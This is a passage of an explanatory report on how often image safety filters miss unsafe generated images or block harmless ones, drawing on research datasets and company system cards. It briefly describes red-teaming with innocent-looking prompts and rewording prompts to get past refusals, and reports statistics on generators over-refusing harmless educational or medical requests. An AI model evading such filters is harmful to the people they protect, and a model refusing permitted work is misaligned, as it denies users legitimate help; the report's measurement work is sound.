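Three of the other outside sets contained only unsafe images. False blocks are impossible on such a set, so precision is always 1 and the F1 score converts directly into a miss rate:

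| Unsafe images | PerspectiveVision's miss rate | GPT-4V's miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pornography, including drawings (1,800) | 3% | 2% |
| Self-harm (594) | 10% | 14% |
| Violent behaviour (132) | 17% | 15% |

Neither model is consistently ahead. Both did much better on pornography than on the other two categories, and this time the base rate can't explain the difference. The open model's results are still impressive, since anyone can run it on their own hardware. It was also more robust to attack, classifying more than 90% of altered images correctly. But it was trained on the dataset's generated images, which came mostly from Stable Diffusion, so it too could face a distribution shift with images from newer generators.

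### Later tests on generated images

*When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (Leng, Chu and colleagues, March 2026) tested three filters on 400 images from newer generators to find an automatic way to count unsafe images. Two people labelled the images and settled their disagreements by discussion. Stable Diffusion's checker agreed with the final labels on 59.0% of the images, the MultiHeaded classifier on 73.5% and OpenAI's Moderation API on 89.2%.

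Misses and false blocks lower an agreement rate equally. The checker's results differed from the people's judgments on 164 of the 400 images, but the published figures don't show how many of these were misses. Many probably were, because the study also used prompts for violence, hate and other disturbing content, and the checker is designed to detect sexual content.

Another experiment in the same study comes closer to measuring a miss rate. Leng and colleagues ran an NSFW detector over the generated images, removed those it flagged, and ran the Moderation API on the rest. One set of 30 detailed prompts produced 300 images from each generator. For one generator, Janus Pro, the API classified 61.3% of the images as unsafe before filtering. The unsafe images that remained after filtering made up 44.3% of the original 300, so the detector missed 72% of the images the API classified as unsafe.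 For another generator, TokenFlow, the figure was 30.0% both before and after filtering, so the detector removed essentially none of the unsafe images. According to the researchers, TokenFlow can't produce explicit imagery, so its unsafe images must have been unsafe in other ways, which a nudity detector was unlikely to catch.

*Red-Teaming NSFW Image Classifiers as Text-to-Image Safeguards* (Xie, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found that classifiers missed between 4.1% and 36% of nude and sexual images, depending on the classifier.

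ShieldGemma 2, which missed about one violating image in ten in its developers' own tests, looks much worse in Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026), in *Going PLACES*, published in May 2026. The researchers worked with universities in Ghana, Nigeria and two parts of India, where students tried to get harmful pictures out of several image generators. For each prompt, a student saw 12 images, picked out any harmful ones and recorded what was wrong with them. Faculty supervisors checked the submissions. The resulting dataset, PLACES, has 26,139 pairs of prompts and images. ShieldGemma 2 passed 55.5% of the images as safe, and the share depended on the harm that the students had recorded:

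| Harm recorded by students | Passed by ShieldGemma 2 |
|---|---|
| Violent or graphic imagery | 48.8% |
| Stereotypes and bias | 50.0% |
| Other harm | 51.2% |
| Hate symbols, hate groups and harassment | 55.9% |
| Sexually explicit imagery | 85.5% |

Rastogi and colleagues ran ShieldGemma 2 with its three standard policies, none of which covers stereotypes, so passing a stereotyped image was usually correct. The 55.5% figure is therefore not the model's miss rate. A flag also doesn't show that the model recognised the harm. It flagged half of the stereotyped images, presumably for some other reason, and the researchers found little agreement between the type of harm it detected and the type the students recorded.

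The 85.5% figure for sexual images is harder to dismiss, because ShieldGemma 2 does have a policy on them. The most likely explanation is that the students and Google differed on what counts as sexually explicit. The example used in the training workshops was a suggestive picture of a partly unclothed woman kneeling in front of a man, which Google's ban on explicit sexual acts might not cover. Only relabelling the images under Google's policy could show how much of the 85.5% comes from different standards, including cultural ones, and how much from real misses.

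### Why a set of harmful images can't give a production miss rate

Even if everyone agreed on the labels, a filter's miss rate on a set like PLACES would not be its miss rate in an app. The FNR depends on which unsafe images are in the test, though not on how many harmless images accompany them.

*Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) describes an older project, a public competition whose first round ran from July to October 2023. Participants submitted prompts that looked harmless but produced unsafe pictures, such as a prompt for a sleeping horse in ketchup to get a picture of what looks like a dead horse in blood. The pictures came from DALL·E 2 and four versions of Stable Diffusion. Five trained raters judged each of the roughly 1,500 submitted images. The researchers compared these judgments with those of seven proprietary image classifiers, counting an image as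 flagged if any of the seven gave it a probability of harm above 50%.

Together, the classifiers missed 14% of the images that most raters had not called safe. They missed only 0.5% of the unsafe images in the sexual group, but 41.2% of those in the violent group. The overall miss rate therefore depends on the mix of images. With nine unsafe sexual images for every violent one, it would be about 4.6%, and with equal numbers, about 21%. Participants in a competition have no reason to produce the same mix as a given app's users.

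The competition's images are a harder test than everyday use for two reasons. The competition rewarded variety and prompts that looked innocent, so it attracted unusual cases. The generators also had some safety filtering, so participants mostly saw images that had already got past it. A harder test is useful for finding weaknesses, which is what Quaye and colleagues wanted, but they advised against treating the dataset as a sufficient safety benchmark on its own.

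Stable Diffusion's checker did far worse on the same images, catching 40% of the unsafe ones. Its narrow list of concepts explains only part of this. The checker flagged about 450 images in total, while at least three of the five raters marked 769 as sexually explicit. Even if every flagged image had been sexually explicit, the checker would have missed more than 40% of the 769.

To measure the miss rate in production, an operator needs people to check a random sample of the images the filter passed. This is expensive because misses are rare among passed images. In this report's opening example, an invented batch of 10,000 images, the filter passed 9,720, of which 10 were unsafe. Someone checking 1,000 passed images would expect to find about one miss. Finding 100 misses, enough for a reasonably precise estimate, would mean checking about 97,000 passed images. Companies have access to such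 images and outside researchers generally don't, but the recall figures companies publish also tend to come from test sets.

### How far can the labels be trusted?

Every miss rate assumes that someone knows which images are unsafe. The three annotators of UnsafeBench often disagreed. Qu and colleagues measured this with Fleiss' kappa, which compares how often annotators agree with how often they would agree by chance:

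κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The annotators' kappa was 0.47, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Researchers conventionally call 0.47 moderate. About 47% of the collected images turned out to be safe, 31% unsafe and 22% too unclear to judge. People assigning those labels at random, in those proportions, would agree on about 37% of images, so a kappa of 0.47 corresponds to agreement on roughly 66%. Two annotators therefore disagreed on about one image in three, although some of these disagreements were only about whether a picture was clear enough to judge.

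The two annotators in the 2026 comparison of three filters had a higher agreement score, 0.786 on Cohen's kappa, a similar measure for two people. They chose only between "safe" and "unsafe", and both had experience judging unsafe images.

How often people agree that an image is unsafe depends heavily on the kind of harm. In the *Adversarial Nibbler* competition, participants marked 821 images as sexually explicit, and at least three of the five raters agreed on 769 of them. Participants also marked 407 images as showing stereotypes or bias, but at least three raters agreed on only 3 of them. Quaye and colleagues suggested that people's views of stereotypes depend on their background and experience. Researchers can measure a miss rate for sexually explicit images against fairly reliable labels, but a miss rate for stereotypes would depend mostly on whose opinion they used.

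Wrong labels distort the measured miss rate most when unsafe images are rare. If 100 of 10,000 images are unsafe and annotators wrongly mark 1% of the harmless ones as unsafe, they add 99 images to the unsafe group. A filter that makes no mistakes would pass all 99, and its measured miss rate would be about 50% because those images count as misses. This is one reason researchers prefer tests with many unsafe images, despite the problems such tests bring.

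### When a classifier is the judge

Many studies use no human labels. To measure how often a generator produces unsafe images, or whether a new safety method works, researchers commonly run NudeNet, Q16 or both on the images and count the flags. Any unsafe image the classifiers miss is therefore counted in favor of the generator or the safety method. Qu and colleagues tested the usual combination, which flags an image if either Q16 or NudeNet does, and found an F1 of 0.665 over the categories that the two cover.

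The choice of judge can decide the result. Quaye, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *From Seed to Harvest*, used language models to expand 1,000 prompts from the competition into about 27,650 new ones and generated over 138,000 images from them. They had three classifiers judge both these images and the ones that people had originally submitted as harmful:

| Share flagged as unsafe | NudeNet | Stable Diffusion's checker | Q16 |
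|---|---|---|---|
| Images people had submitted as harmful | 41% | 15% | 18% |
| Images from the expanded prompts | 31% | 36% | 12% |

The new prompts were less effective than the old ones at producing unsafe images according to NudeNet and Q16, but more than twice as effective according to Stable Diffusion's checker. People would have to label a sample to determine which result is right. In the top row, a person had chosen every image as harmful, yet no classifier flagged even half of them.

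A classifier's misses matter most when the miss rate varies with the thing under study. Suppose 40% of a generator's images are nudes and the classifier detects 90% of them, so the measured share is 36%. Researchers then apply a safety method meant to stop the generator from producing nudes. The method has no effect on nudity but makes the images look more like paintings, and the classifier now detects only half of the nudes. The measured share drops to 20%, so the method appears to have removed almost half of the nudity. The oil-painting experiment suggests that this could happen with the classifiers researchers actually use.

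Checking the classifier against human judgments first, as Leng and colleagues did, reduces the danger. They also repeated their main comparison with MultiHeaded, the runner-up, in place of the Moderation API. They had concluded that generators built around a language model produce more unsafe images than diffusion models, the older type that includes Stable Diffusion. The overall pattern held with MultiHeaded, but some details changed. On the set of 30 detailed prompts, the API had rated all five of the newer generators less safe than both versions of Stable Diffusion, while MultiHeaded rated one of the five, Janus, safer than either version.

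## How often do they block harmless images?

The false positive rate depends on which harmless images the filter checks. One classifier flagged only one of 11,685 photographs without people, while another flagged almost half of a set of contemporary nudes. Researchers have measured false blocks mostly on photographs and on art made by people. For generated images, they have mostly counted refusals, which can come from any check in the system, not just the image classifier.

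### Everyday photographs

The 2024 audit by Leu and colleagues tested the five-class network, LAION's NSFW detector and Stable Diffusion's safety checker, all without modification. The photographs of people came from Google Conceptual Captions (GCC), a set of captioned pictures gathered automatically from the web, and MSCOCO, which shows common objects in everyday scenes. As a control, the researchers drew a random sample from PASS, a collection designed to contain no people. They treated every picture as safe, so every flag counted as a false block.

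| Pictures flagged | No people (11,685) | GCC (11,106) | MSCOCO (11,628) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-class network | 10 (0.09%) | 68 (0.61%) | 49 (0.42%) |
| LAION's NSFW detector | 1 (0.01%) | 834 (7.5%) | 249 (2.1%) |
| Stable Diffusion's checker | 131 (1.1%) | 520 (4.7%) | 144 (1.2%) |

LAION's detector flagged almost no pictures without people, but about one in 13 from GCC. If 1% of the pictures reaching a filter were unsafe and the harmless ones resembled GCC's, at most 12% of this detector's blocks would be correct, even if it caught every unsafe picture. Under the same assumptions, at most 62% of the five-class network's blocks would be correct.

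The percentages in the table are calculated from the counts. The paper gives the five-class network's control rate as 0.397%, but 10 flags among 11,685 pictures is 0.086%. By the counts, the network flagged MSCOCO's pictures of people about five times as often as pictures without people, whereas by the printed rate it flagged both about equally often.

The network has the lowest rates on both sets of people, but it may not be the best filter, because the audit did not measure how often the filters missed unsafe images. Leu and colleagues knew of no reliable collection of unsafe images and had ethical concerns about downloading and keeping such material.

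Some of the flags might also be correct under a strict policy. GCC's collection method was the most lenient of the three, and Leu and colleagues suspect that it let in more borderline pictures. This could explain why every classifier flagged GCC more often than MSCOCO. Still, many of the flagged pictures they looked through showed people playing sport, eating or posing for a camera. The flag rates also varied with the apparent gender, skin tone and age of the people pictured, most of all with gender.

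### Sausages, bananas and doughnuts

Leu and colleagues made heat maps of the misjudged pictures to find out what had triggered the flags. For the two classifiers built on CLIP, they hid random parts of a picture, reran the classifier and recorded how the result changed. The parts that changed the result most when hidden were the ones the decision depended on.

Stable Diffusion's checker flagged several pictures because of a sausage or a banana, and others because of the hole in a doughnut. Leu and colleagues suspect that some of the checker's 17 hidden concepts represent similar shapes. Such confusions probably account for some of the checker's 131 flags on pictures without people. The other two classifiers flagged none of the pictures that showed only food.

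The five-class network wrongly flagged some pictures of people eating, and its heat maps centred on the mouth and face instead of the food. The researchers couldn't tell whether it had linked open mouths with sex or was reacting to close-ups of faces. It also flagged pictures of hands, possibly because they show a lot of bare skin.

These were all photographs, but filters can also block harmless generated images. Someone who asks Stable Diffusion for a hot dog could get a black image, for a reason that isn't obvious from the prompt.

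### Nudes in art

Whether a painted nude counts as harmless depends on the policy, unlike a picture of a sausage, which is harmless under any policy. In *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity*, Riccio and colleagues assumed a policy that allows nudity in art but not pornography, and counted every flagged artwork as a false block.

The researchers tested NudeNet's whole-picture classifier, OpenNSFW2 (a network that Yahoo has used) and Private Detector, from the dating app Bumble. One test set contained 3,173 nudes from the online collection WikiArt. A smaller one contained 143 contemporary works that online platforms, mostly Instagram and Facebook, had removed. The artists had supplied these to Don't Delete Art, which campaigns against such removals. For comparison, the researchers added 3,043 pornographic pictures from Reddit.

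| Share flagged | NudeNet | OpenNSFW2 | Private Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiArt nudes | 8.0% | 35.8% | 7.4% |
| Removed contemporary works | 34.7% | 47.9% | 21.5% |
| Pornography | 95.8% | 94.7% | 72.2% |

NudeNet did better than OpenNSFW2 on all three sets, with fewer false blocks and slightly fewer misses. Private Detector blocked the least art, but it also missed 28% of the pornography. Riccio and colleagues concluded that it was more permissive about nudity in general and no better at recognising art.

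The rates for the removed works don't apply to contemporary art as a whole, because the set includes only works that a platform had taken down. Even so, each classifier passed more than half of them. The platforms may have used stricter classifiers or rules, or classifiers may have improved since the removals, which began in 2016. All three classifiers flagged 5 of the 143 works, and all three passed 55. They disagreed on the other 83, so whether each of those was blocked would depend on which classifier an operator chose.

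The classifiers flagged older works most often. Among nudes of women, OpenNSFW2 flagged 50.8% of those from before 1800 and 20.6% of those from 2000 onwards. The other two classifiers also had their highest rates on art from before 1900. Older painters' realism may be the reason, since a realistic body looks more like a photograph, but the study didn't test this. An artist's individual style also seems to matter. All three classifiers flagged 11 of the 53 WikiArt works by Zinaida Serebriakova, but only 3 of the 54 by Amedeo Modigliani, whose figures are more stylised.

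Riccio and colleagues then tried fine-tuning, which means training an existing classifier further on new examples. After training on most of the WikiArt and Reddit pictures, all three classifiers got more than 95% right on the pictures kept back for testing. On the removed works, which were not used in training, false blocks barely changed for NudeNet (from 34.7% to about 36%), fell for OpenNSFW2 (from 47.9% to 42%) and nearly doubled for Private Detector (from 21.5% to 42%).

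A likely explanation is that the classifiers had learned to tell paintings from photographs. That is enough to separate WikiArt from Reddit pornography, but 67% of the removed works were photographs or photorealistic drawings.

A method based on CLIP did better without any retraining. The researchers wrote five phrases for art, such as "Fine Art Nudity", and five for pornography, such as "Obscene Nudity", and classified each picture by how close its embedding was to those of the ten phrases. It wrongly blocked 15.3% of the removed works and 2.1% of the WikiArt nudes, and missed 17.2% of the pornography. It beat Private Detector on all three sets. Compared with NudeNet, it wrongly blocked less art but missed more pornography, of which NudeNet missed only 4.2%.

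The only text this method uses is the list of category names. It does not take into account a work's title, the artist's explanation or where the picture appeared, any of which might help a human moderator decide.

### Medical and educational pictures

The evidence on medical images is mostly single cases, which show that false blocks happen but not how often. For The Guardian's *‘There Is No Standard’* (2023), two journalists ran hundreds of photographs through classifiers that Google, Microsoft and Amazon offer to other businesses. One, released by the US National Cancer Institute, demonstrated a clinical breast examination. Google's classifier gave it the highest possible score for "raciness", Microsoft's classified it as "explicitly sexual in nature" with 82% confidence, and Amazon's labelled it "explicit nudity".

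Microsoft's result is plainly wrong. Amazon's label may accurately describe a bare breast, and the company told the newspaper that its service only returns labels and doesn't decide whether a picture is appropriate. If the label is accurate, the false block would come from an operator who blocked everything with that label and made no exception for medical images.

Microsoft's classifier also rated a photograph of a pregnant belly as sexually suggestive, with 90% confidence. The journalists tested some pictures by Bec Wood, an Australian photographer of pregnancy and breastfeeding, and the classifiers rated some of them as racy, nude or explicitly sexual. Wood told The Guardian that Instagram had taken down some of her work and that she had started covering nipples in her pictures to protect her account. The newspaper did not establish that Instagram used any of these three classifiers.

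A better-documented case comes from Brazil, where an Instagram user posted a pink picture in October 2020 to raise awareness of breast cancer. It contained eight photographs of symptoms, five of which showed uncovered nipples. A classifier trained to find nudity in photographs detected and removed the post, according to the text of the Oversight Board's decision on the legal site CYRILLA. The board is an outside body that reviews moderation decisions by Instagram's owner, Facebook (now Meta). It ruled that the removal was a mistake because Facebook's rules specifically allowed uncovered nipples for breast cancer awareness. It also noted that the automated system had failed to recognise the words "breast cancer", which appeared in Portuguese on the picture.

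The classifier detected the nudity correctly but had no means of applying the exception. In July 2021 the company improved its detection of text about breast cancer. Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer* reports that, over 30 days in early 2023, this change helped send human reviewers 2,500 more posts that the system would previously have removed. Some of those posts may have broken the rules anyway. An image generator can't easily rely on human reviewers in this way, because its users expect a picture within seconds or minutes.

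Health educators face similar problems with generated images. Döring, Le and Shevtsova (2026) use the term "over-blocking" for a generator's refusal of a legitimate prompt, and name sex education, reproductive health and the prevention of gendered violence as fields at risk. A filter may fail to distinguish a sexualised picture of a child from a picture for a campaign against child marriage. Döring and colleagues describe a study of 600 outputs from 15 generators, all about menstruation and intended for an educational brochure. Coders recorded whether each output was an image or a blocking message, and in a check of 60 outputs two coders agreed every time. The article explains how to count refusals but doesn't report how many there were. Counting blocking messages also can't show whether a prompt check or an output filter caused a refusal.

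In other cases, company rules block harmless images. For *Demographic inaccuracies and biases in the depiction of patients*, researchers wanted portraits of patients with 14 diseases, but they had to leave out DALL·E, Gemini and Stable Diffusion because company guidelines prohibited pictures of patients.

Some prompt checks have reacted to a single word. A writer for The Intercept (2023) asked two generators for an image of abortion pills in the style of Matisse. DALL·E 2 displayed a message that the request might not follow its content policy, and Midjourney displayed one that the word "abortion" was banned. A better output filter would not have helped, because neither generator produced an image for it to check.

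### When a generator refuses a harmless request

Refusals are easier to count than an output filter's mistakes, since a researcher needs only to send prompts and see what comes back. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents 4,600 harmless prompts that sound risky, in nine categories. For most categories, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash turned harmless questions that chat models tend to refuse into requests for pictures. For example, a question about James Bond's driving licence became a request for a picture of his licensing record. For violence and discrimination, Gemini wrote the prompts from scratch.

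Gemini then removed prompts it judged harmful. People checked a sample from each category and found that more than 92% of the prompts Gemini had called harmless were harmless. Finally, the researchers sent each prompt eight times to Chameleon-7B, an open model, and kept those it refused often enough. They also had Gemini write harmful counterparts.

The main test used 200 harmless prompts per category, or 100 for the version of DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT, where the researchers had to work by hand:

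| Share of prompts refused | DALL·E 3 (for developers) | DALL·E 3 (in ChatGPT) | Imagen 3 | FLUX1.1-Pro | Stable Diffusion 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, all categories | 18.5% | 51.7% | 29.1% | 35.9% | 2.0% |
| Harmless, sexual content | 34.0% | 36.5% | 68.0% | 62.0% | 7.5% |
| Harmless, violence | 15.0% | 34.0% | 32.5% | 86.5% | 1.5% |
| Harmless, individual privacy | 7.5% | 88.0% | 36.0% | 14.5% | 0.0% |
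| Harmful, all categories | 57.2% | 76.3% | 48.6% | 54.6% | 3.0% |

The researchers chose prompts that were likely to be refused, so ordinary users would see far fewer refusals. The figures are more useful for comparing systems. The two versions of DALL·E 3 use the same image model, but the one in ChatGPT refused nearly three times as many harmless prompts as the other. Cheng and colleagues suspect that OpenAI applied stricter policies to ChatGPT because the general public uses it.

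They also measured how often each system responded safely to the harmful prompts, either by refusing or by drawing something that a majority of three vision-language models judged harmless. Systems that responded safely more often also tended to refuse more harmless prompts, with a Spearman correlation of 0.898 (a value of 1 would mean the two rankings were identical). But the developer version of DALL·E 3 refused fewer harmless prompts than Imagen 3 or FLUX1.1-Pro and also responded safely to more of the harmful ones (67.4%, compared with 57.5% and 62.2%).

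None of these figures is an output filter's false positive rate. DALL·E 3 and Imagen 3 check both the prompt and the picture, and the user can't tell which check caused a refusal. The figures for FLUX1.1-Pro and Stable Diffusion 3.5 come closer, because Cheng and colleagues attribute those refusals to classifiers that examine the finished picture. But a blacked-out picture may have been blocked correctly, because a generator can draw something unsafe from a harmless prompt.

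Stable Diffusion 3.5 hid almost nothing, and the vision-language models judged only 6.0% of its results from the harmless prompts about violence to be harmful. If FLUX1.1-Pro produced similar images, most of the 86.5% it withheld were blocked wrongly, although the researchers had set its filter to the strictest level. Stable Diffusion's own checker has the opposite weakness of blocking too little. It blocked only 3.0% of the results from harmful prompts, barely more than the 2.0% it blocked from harmless ones.

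When prompts involved illegal activities, FLUX1.1-Pro and the ChatGPT version of DALL·E 3 refused more of the harmless prompts than of the harmful ones. For example, a prompt for a video game scene about planning heroin smuggling routes was refused, while a prompt for a realistic meeting about the same thing was accepted.

Cheng and colleagues also asked Gemini to reword harmless prompts. For prompts about illegal activities, rewording cut the refusal rate of DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT from 74% to 3%, but only 44% of the reworded prompts kept their original meaning. FLUX1.1-Pro's refusal rate fell less, from 72.5% to 46%. One would expect a smaller drop from a filter that checks the image, because rewording helps only if it changes the generated image.

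*InGuard* (2026) tested several generators and found that classifiers that checked the prompt flagged between 35% and 49% of requests that produced safe images. According to the paper, these figures measure disagreement between prompt checks and image checks, not the share of requests that a complete system would disrupt.

Newer generators still vary widely in how often they return no image. In *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), a test of stereotypes in generated images, Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21.2% of requests, compared with 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT Image 2. For prompts about race, Nano Banana 2's rate was 44.0%. It refused some neutral prompts on all three attempts, including one about "Bangladesh's social environment toward women". Its interactive version responded to such prompts with text, which suggests that the model itself often refused before there was an image to filter.

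GPT Image 2's low figure came from one set of prompts, and the model can still refuse other harmless requests. In *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), which tests AI tools on designing interactive stories, GPT Image 2 refused to draw a map for an escape from a mental hospital.

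## What do AI companies' own figures show?

A company that runs a generator can inspect both the pictures its filter blocked and those it passed, so it can measure how often the filter blocks acceptable pictures and how often it misses unacceptable ones. OpenAI published both error rates for its video generator Sora 2 in September 2025. A year later, it published a figure for ChatGPT Images 2.5 that is easy to mistake for a miss rate but measures something else. Google, Microsoft and Black Forest Labs describe their filters without giving error rates.

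### Both error rates for Sora 2

OpenAI took thousands of hostile prompts from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to get forbidden content out of a system. It sorted the prompts by use case and policy area and ran them through a "helpful-only" version of the video model, presumably one not trained to refuse. It then graded the videos and turned them into an automated test of the filter. The results are for the whole output check, which covers sound as well as pictures, not just an image classifier.

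The card gives the share of unsafe videos that the filter blocked, which is recall, and the share of harmless videos that it passed. Subtracting each from 100% gives the two error rates:

| Category | Unsafe videos blocked | Harmless videos passed | FNR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult nudity or sexual content, no real person's likeness | 96.04% | 96.20% | 3.96% | 3.80% |
| Adult nudity or sexual content, with a real person's likeness | 98.40% | 97.60% | 1.60% | 2.40% |
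| Self-harm | 99.70% | 94.60% | 0.30% | 5.40% |
| Violence and gore | 95.10% | 97.00% | 4.90% | 3.00% |
| Political persuasion that breaks the rules | 95.52% | 98.67% | 4.48% | 1.33% |
| Extremism and hate | 96.82% | 99.11% | 3.18% | 0.89% |

In the first row, the two error rates are nearly equal. For self-harm, the FPR is 18 times the FNR. A stricter threshold would produce that pattern, and OpenAI might reasonably want one for videos that could encourage suicide, but it did not publish its thresholds. For extremism and hate, misses are more common than false positives.

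Nudity with a real person's likeness had both fewer misses and fewer false blocks than nudity without, so a stricter threshold can't explain the difference. The extra classifiers OpenAI applied to videos of real people may have helped, or that part of the test may have been easier. Chance could also account for some of the gap, because OpenAI didn't report how many videos were in each category. If the real-person category included 250 harmless videos, its FPR of 2.40% would mean six false blocks. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 1% to 5%, which includes the other category's 3.80%.

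OpenAI also used what it learned from red-teaming to adjust its classifiers' thresholds. It does not say in the card whether it used the same prompts for tuning and testing. If it did, the filter would do better on this test than on new prompts.

### How many of the blocks would be correct?

The filter's precision, the share of its blocks that are correct, depends on the base rate, which OpenAI did not publish for Sora 2.

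Suppose that 100,000 videos reach the filter and 10% of them contain forbidden nudity of the kind in the first row. Of the 10,000 unsafe videos, the filter blocks 96.04%, or 9,604. Of the 90,000 harmless ones, it blocks 3.80%, or 3,420. It therefore blocks 13,024 videos in total, and its precision is 9,604 divided by 13,024, or about 74%. The same steps for lower base rates give:

| Base rate | Unsafe videos | Correct blocks | Harmless videos | False blocks | Precision |
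|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 9,604 | 90,000 | 3,420 | 9,604 / 13,024 = 74% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 960 | 99,000 | 3,762 | 960 / 4,722 = 20% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 96 | 99,900 | 3,796 | 96 / 3,892 = 2.5% |

At a base rate of 0.1%, about 39 of every 40 blocks would be mistakes.

At a base rate of 1%, the same arithmetic would give a precision of about 16% for self-harm and 52% for extremism and hate, even though the filter missed extremist and hateful videos more than ten times as often as those about self-harm.

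None of these percentages is an estimate for the Sora app, because the test prompts were much harder than ordinary traffic. OpenAI does not explain in the card how it chose the harmless videos. If they came from the same hostile prompts, many probably resembled forbidden ones. An ordinary video, such as one of a dog catching a frisbee, is far less likely to set off a nudity filter. If the FPR were 0.1% instead of 3.80%, precision at a base rate of 1% would rise from 20% to 91%.

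Recall could well be lower in the app than in the test. The helpful-only model presumably produced some blatantly unsafe videos from prompts that the released system would have blocked. In the app, the unsafe videos that reach the output filter come from prompts that passed the input check, so they may be subtler. But recall has little effect on precision here. If it fell from 96% to 80%, precision at a base rate of 1% would drop only from 20% to about 18%.

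The figures also describe Sora 2 at its launch, when OpenAI restricted uploads of photographs of realistic people. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) reports that by March 2026 users could make videos from photographs of family and friends, under stricter checks. It gives no new error rates. Sora has been unavailable since April 26, 2026.

### The end-to-end figure for ChatGPT Images 2.5

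For ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI tested the whole system, from the prompt to the finished picture. It wrote prompts designed to produce forbidden images and recorded whether the user would get a safe image, an unsafe image, or no image because a check had blocked something. The user would get an unsafe image for 1.09% of the prompts with Sunburst and 1.41% with Flare, the two models in the release, compared with 1.64% with the previous version, Images 2.0.

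Here are the results for Sunburst in some of the policy areas, with the previous version's unsafe images for comparison:

| Policy area | Safe image | Blocked | Unsafe image shown | Unsafe image shown by Images 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 2.07% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 1.93% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% | 1.51% |
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% | 2.56% |
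| Wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 2.45% |
| All areas | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 1.64% |

OpenAI calculated the 1.09% by dividing the misses by the number of prompts, most of which ended in a safe image, so it isn't the output filter's FNR, which divides the misses by the number of unsafe images. If a filter misses 5% of unsafe images and the generator draws something unsafe for 20 of every 100 prompts, 1% of the prompts will end in an unsafe image. If the generator does so for 60 of every 100, the figure will be 3%, although the filter is no worse. The choice of denominator also made a large difference in the test in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), where 27 unsafe images got past every check. That was 0.9% of all the images generated but 3.9% of the unsafe ones.

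A reader also can't work out the output filter's FNR from the table. Of the Sunburst prompts that ended in either a block or an unsafe image, 4.7% ended in an unsafe image (1.09 divided by 22.99). But the blocks include requests the system stopped before generating an image, so using this percentage as the FNR would count the prompt checks' blocks as the output filter's.

The middle column can also include false blocks. OpenAI calls this outcome "Unsafe Generation Blocked", but defines it as any test prompt that the moderation system blocked so that no image appeared. The test would therefore count a block as a success even if the prompt would have led to a harmless picture. A system that refused every request would get a perfect 0% for unsafe images shown. OpenAI provides no false-block rate, which would reveal this problem, and no breakdown by the people depicted. In one narrow area, dangerous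 biological information, it describes its monitor's recall and precision as comparable to those of its text systems, but gives neither number.

The fall from 1.64% to 1.09%, a drop of a third, was not statistically significant, and neither was any other difference in unsafe images shown. OpenAI used McNemar's test, which compares two systems on the same prompts and counts only the prompts where their outcomes differ. The percentages for sexual prompts are consistent with a set of 193 prompts, with four unsafe images from Images 2.0 and one from Sunburst. If those five images came from different prompts, the p-value is the chance that five coin tosses would split 4 to 1 or more unevenly, in either direction. This is 37.5%, far above the usual cut-off of 5%.

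The 0.00% for extremism is even weaker evidence. The percentages in that row are consistent with a set of only 39 prompts, in which case the previous version's 2.56% was a single image. A system that failed on 7% of such prompts in the long run would still have about a 1 in 17 chance of no failures on 39 prompts.

Two other changes were significant. With the new system, the share of prompts that ended in a safe image rose from 75.2% to 77.0%, and the share blocked fell from 23.1% to 21.9%. However, OpenAI can't show that fewer unsafe images got through.

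Comparisons between cards are less reliable than comparisons within one. In April 2026, OpenAI reported that 0.9% of the images from Images 2.0 were unsafe and undetected. In September, it reported 1.64% for the same version, which it was using as a baseline. Different prompts, different grading or changes to the safeguards could each explain the increase.

### What other companies publish

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) rates artistic performance with Elo scores, a system borrowed from chess, based on human judges' comparisons of pictures from competing generators. Each score has a margin of error. For safety, the card only lists precautions, including "safety filtering". Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) does the same. Both say Google is trying to reduce "false positives and negatives" in its automated evaluations, but these are not necessarily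 errors made by the filter that users encounter.

For video, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) mentions "advanced production filters" and names two safety concerns, deliberate misuse and failures during harmless use. These are roughly the situations in which an operator would want to know about misses and false blocks, respectively, but the card gives no figures for either.

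Google publishes some safety results for its text models. The card for Gemini 3.1 Flash Image refers readers to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* for more on content safety. There, Google says its staff reviewed the losses in its automated safety tests and found that nearly all were false positives or "not egregious". Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* gives changes from the previous model, including −3.9% for text safety and +0.8% for unjustified refusals. It doesn't give the starting values, so readers can't tell how often either error happens, and these tests covered the model's written answers, not images.

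Microsoft describes its tests in more detail but doesn't publish the figures. Its *MAI-Image-2 Model Card* (2026) reports that the company's red team attacked the model in eight categories of harm, before and after the developers added safeguards. The number of problems "decreased significantly", though the card doesn't give either count, and most of the remaining problems took moderate to high effort to reproduce. The *MAI-Image-2.6 / MAI-Image-2.6-Flash Model Card* (2026) confirms that the newer generator filters both prompts and outputs. It calls the generator's safety "broadly consistent with the prior model version" but gives no rate for either version.

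Black Forest Labs, which makes the FLUX image generators, paid an outside firm, Cinder, to test its models. Cinder used roughly 3,800 prompts for sexual images of real people without their consent or of children, and human labellers judged the results. Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) reports that its FLUX.2 models had less than a tenth as many vulnerabilities as other leading open models. But the company's chart shows each model's rate relative to the worst one tested, so readers can't recover the actual rates. More importantly, the tests measured what the generators produced, not how accurately output filters judged it. The company says later tests suggested that standard moderation could nearly eliminate the remaining vulnerabilities, but it gives neither a miss rate nor a false-block rate.

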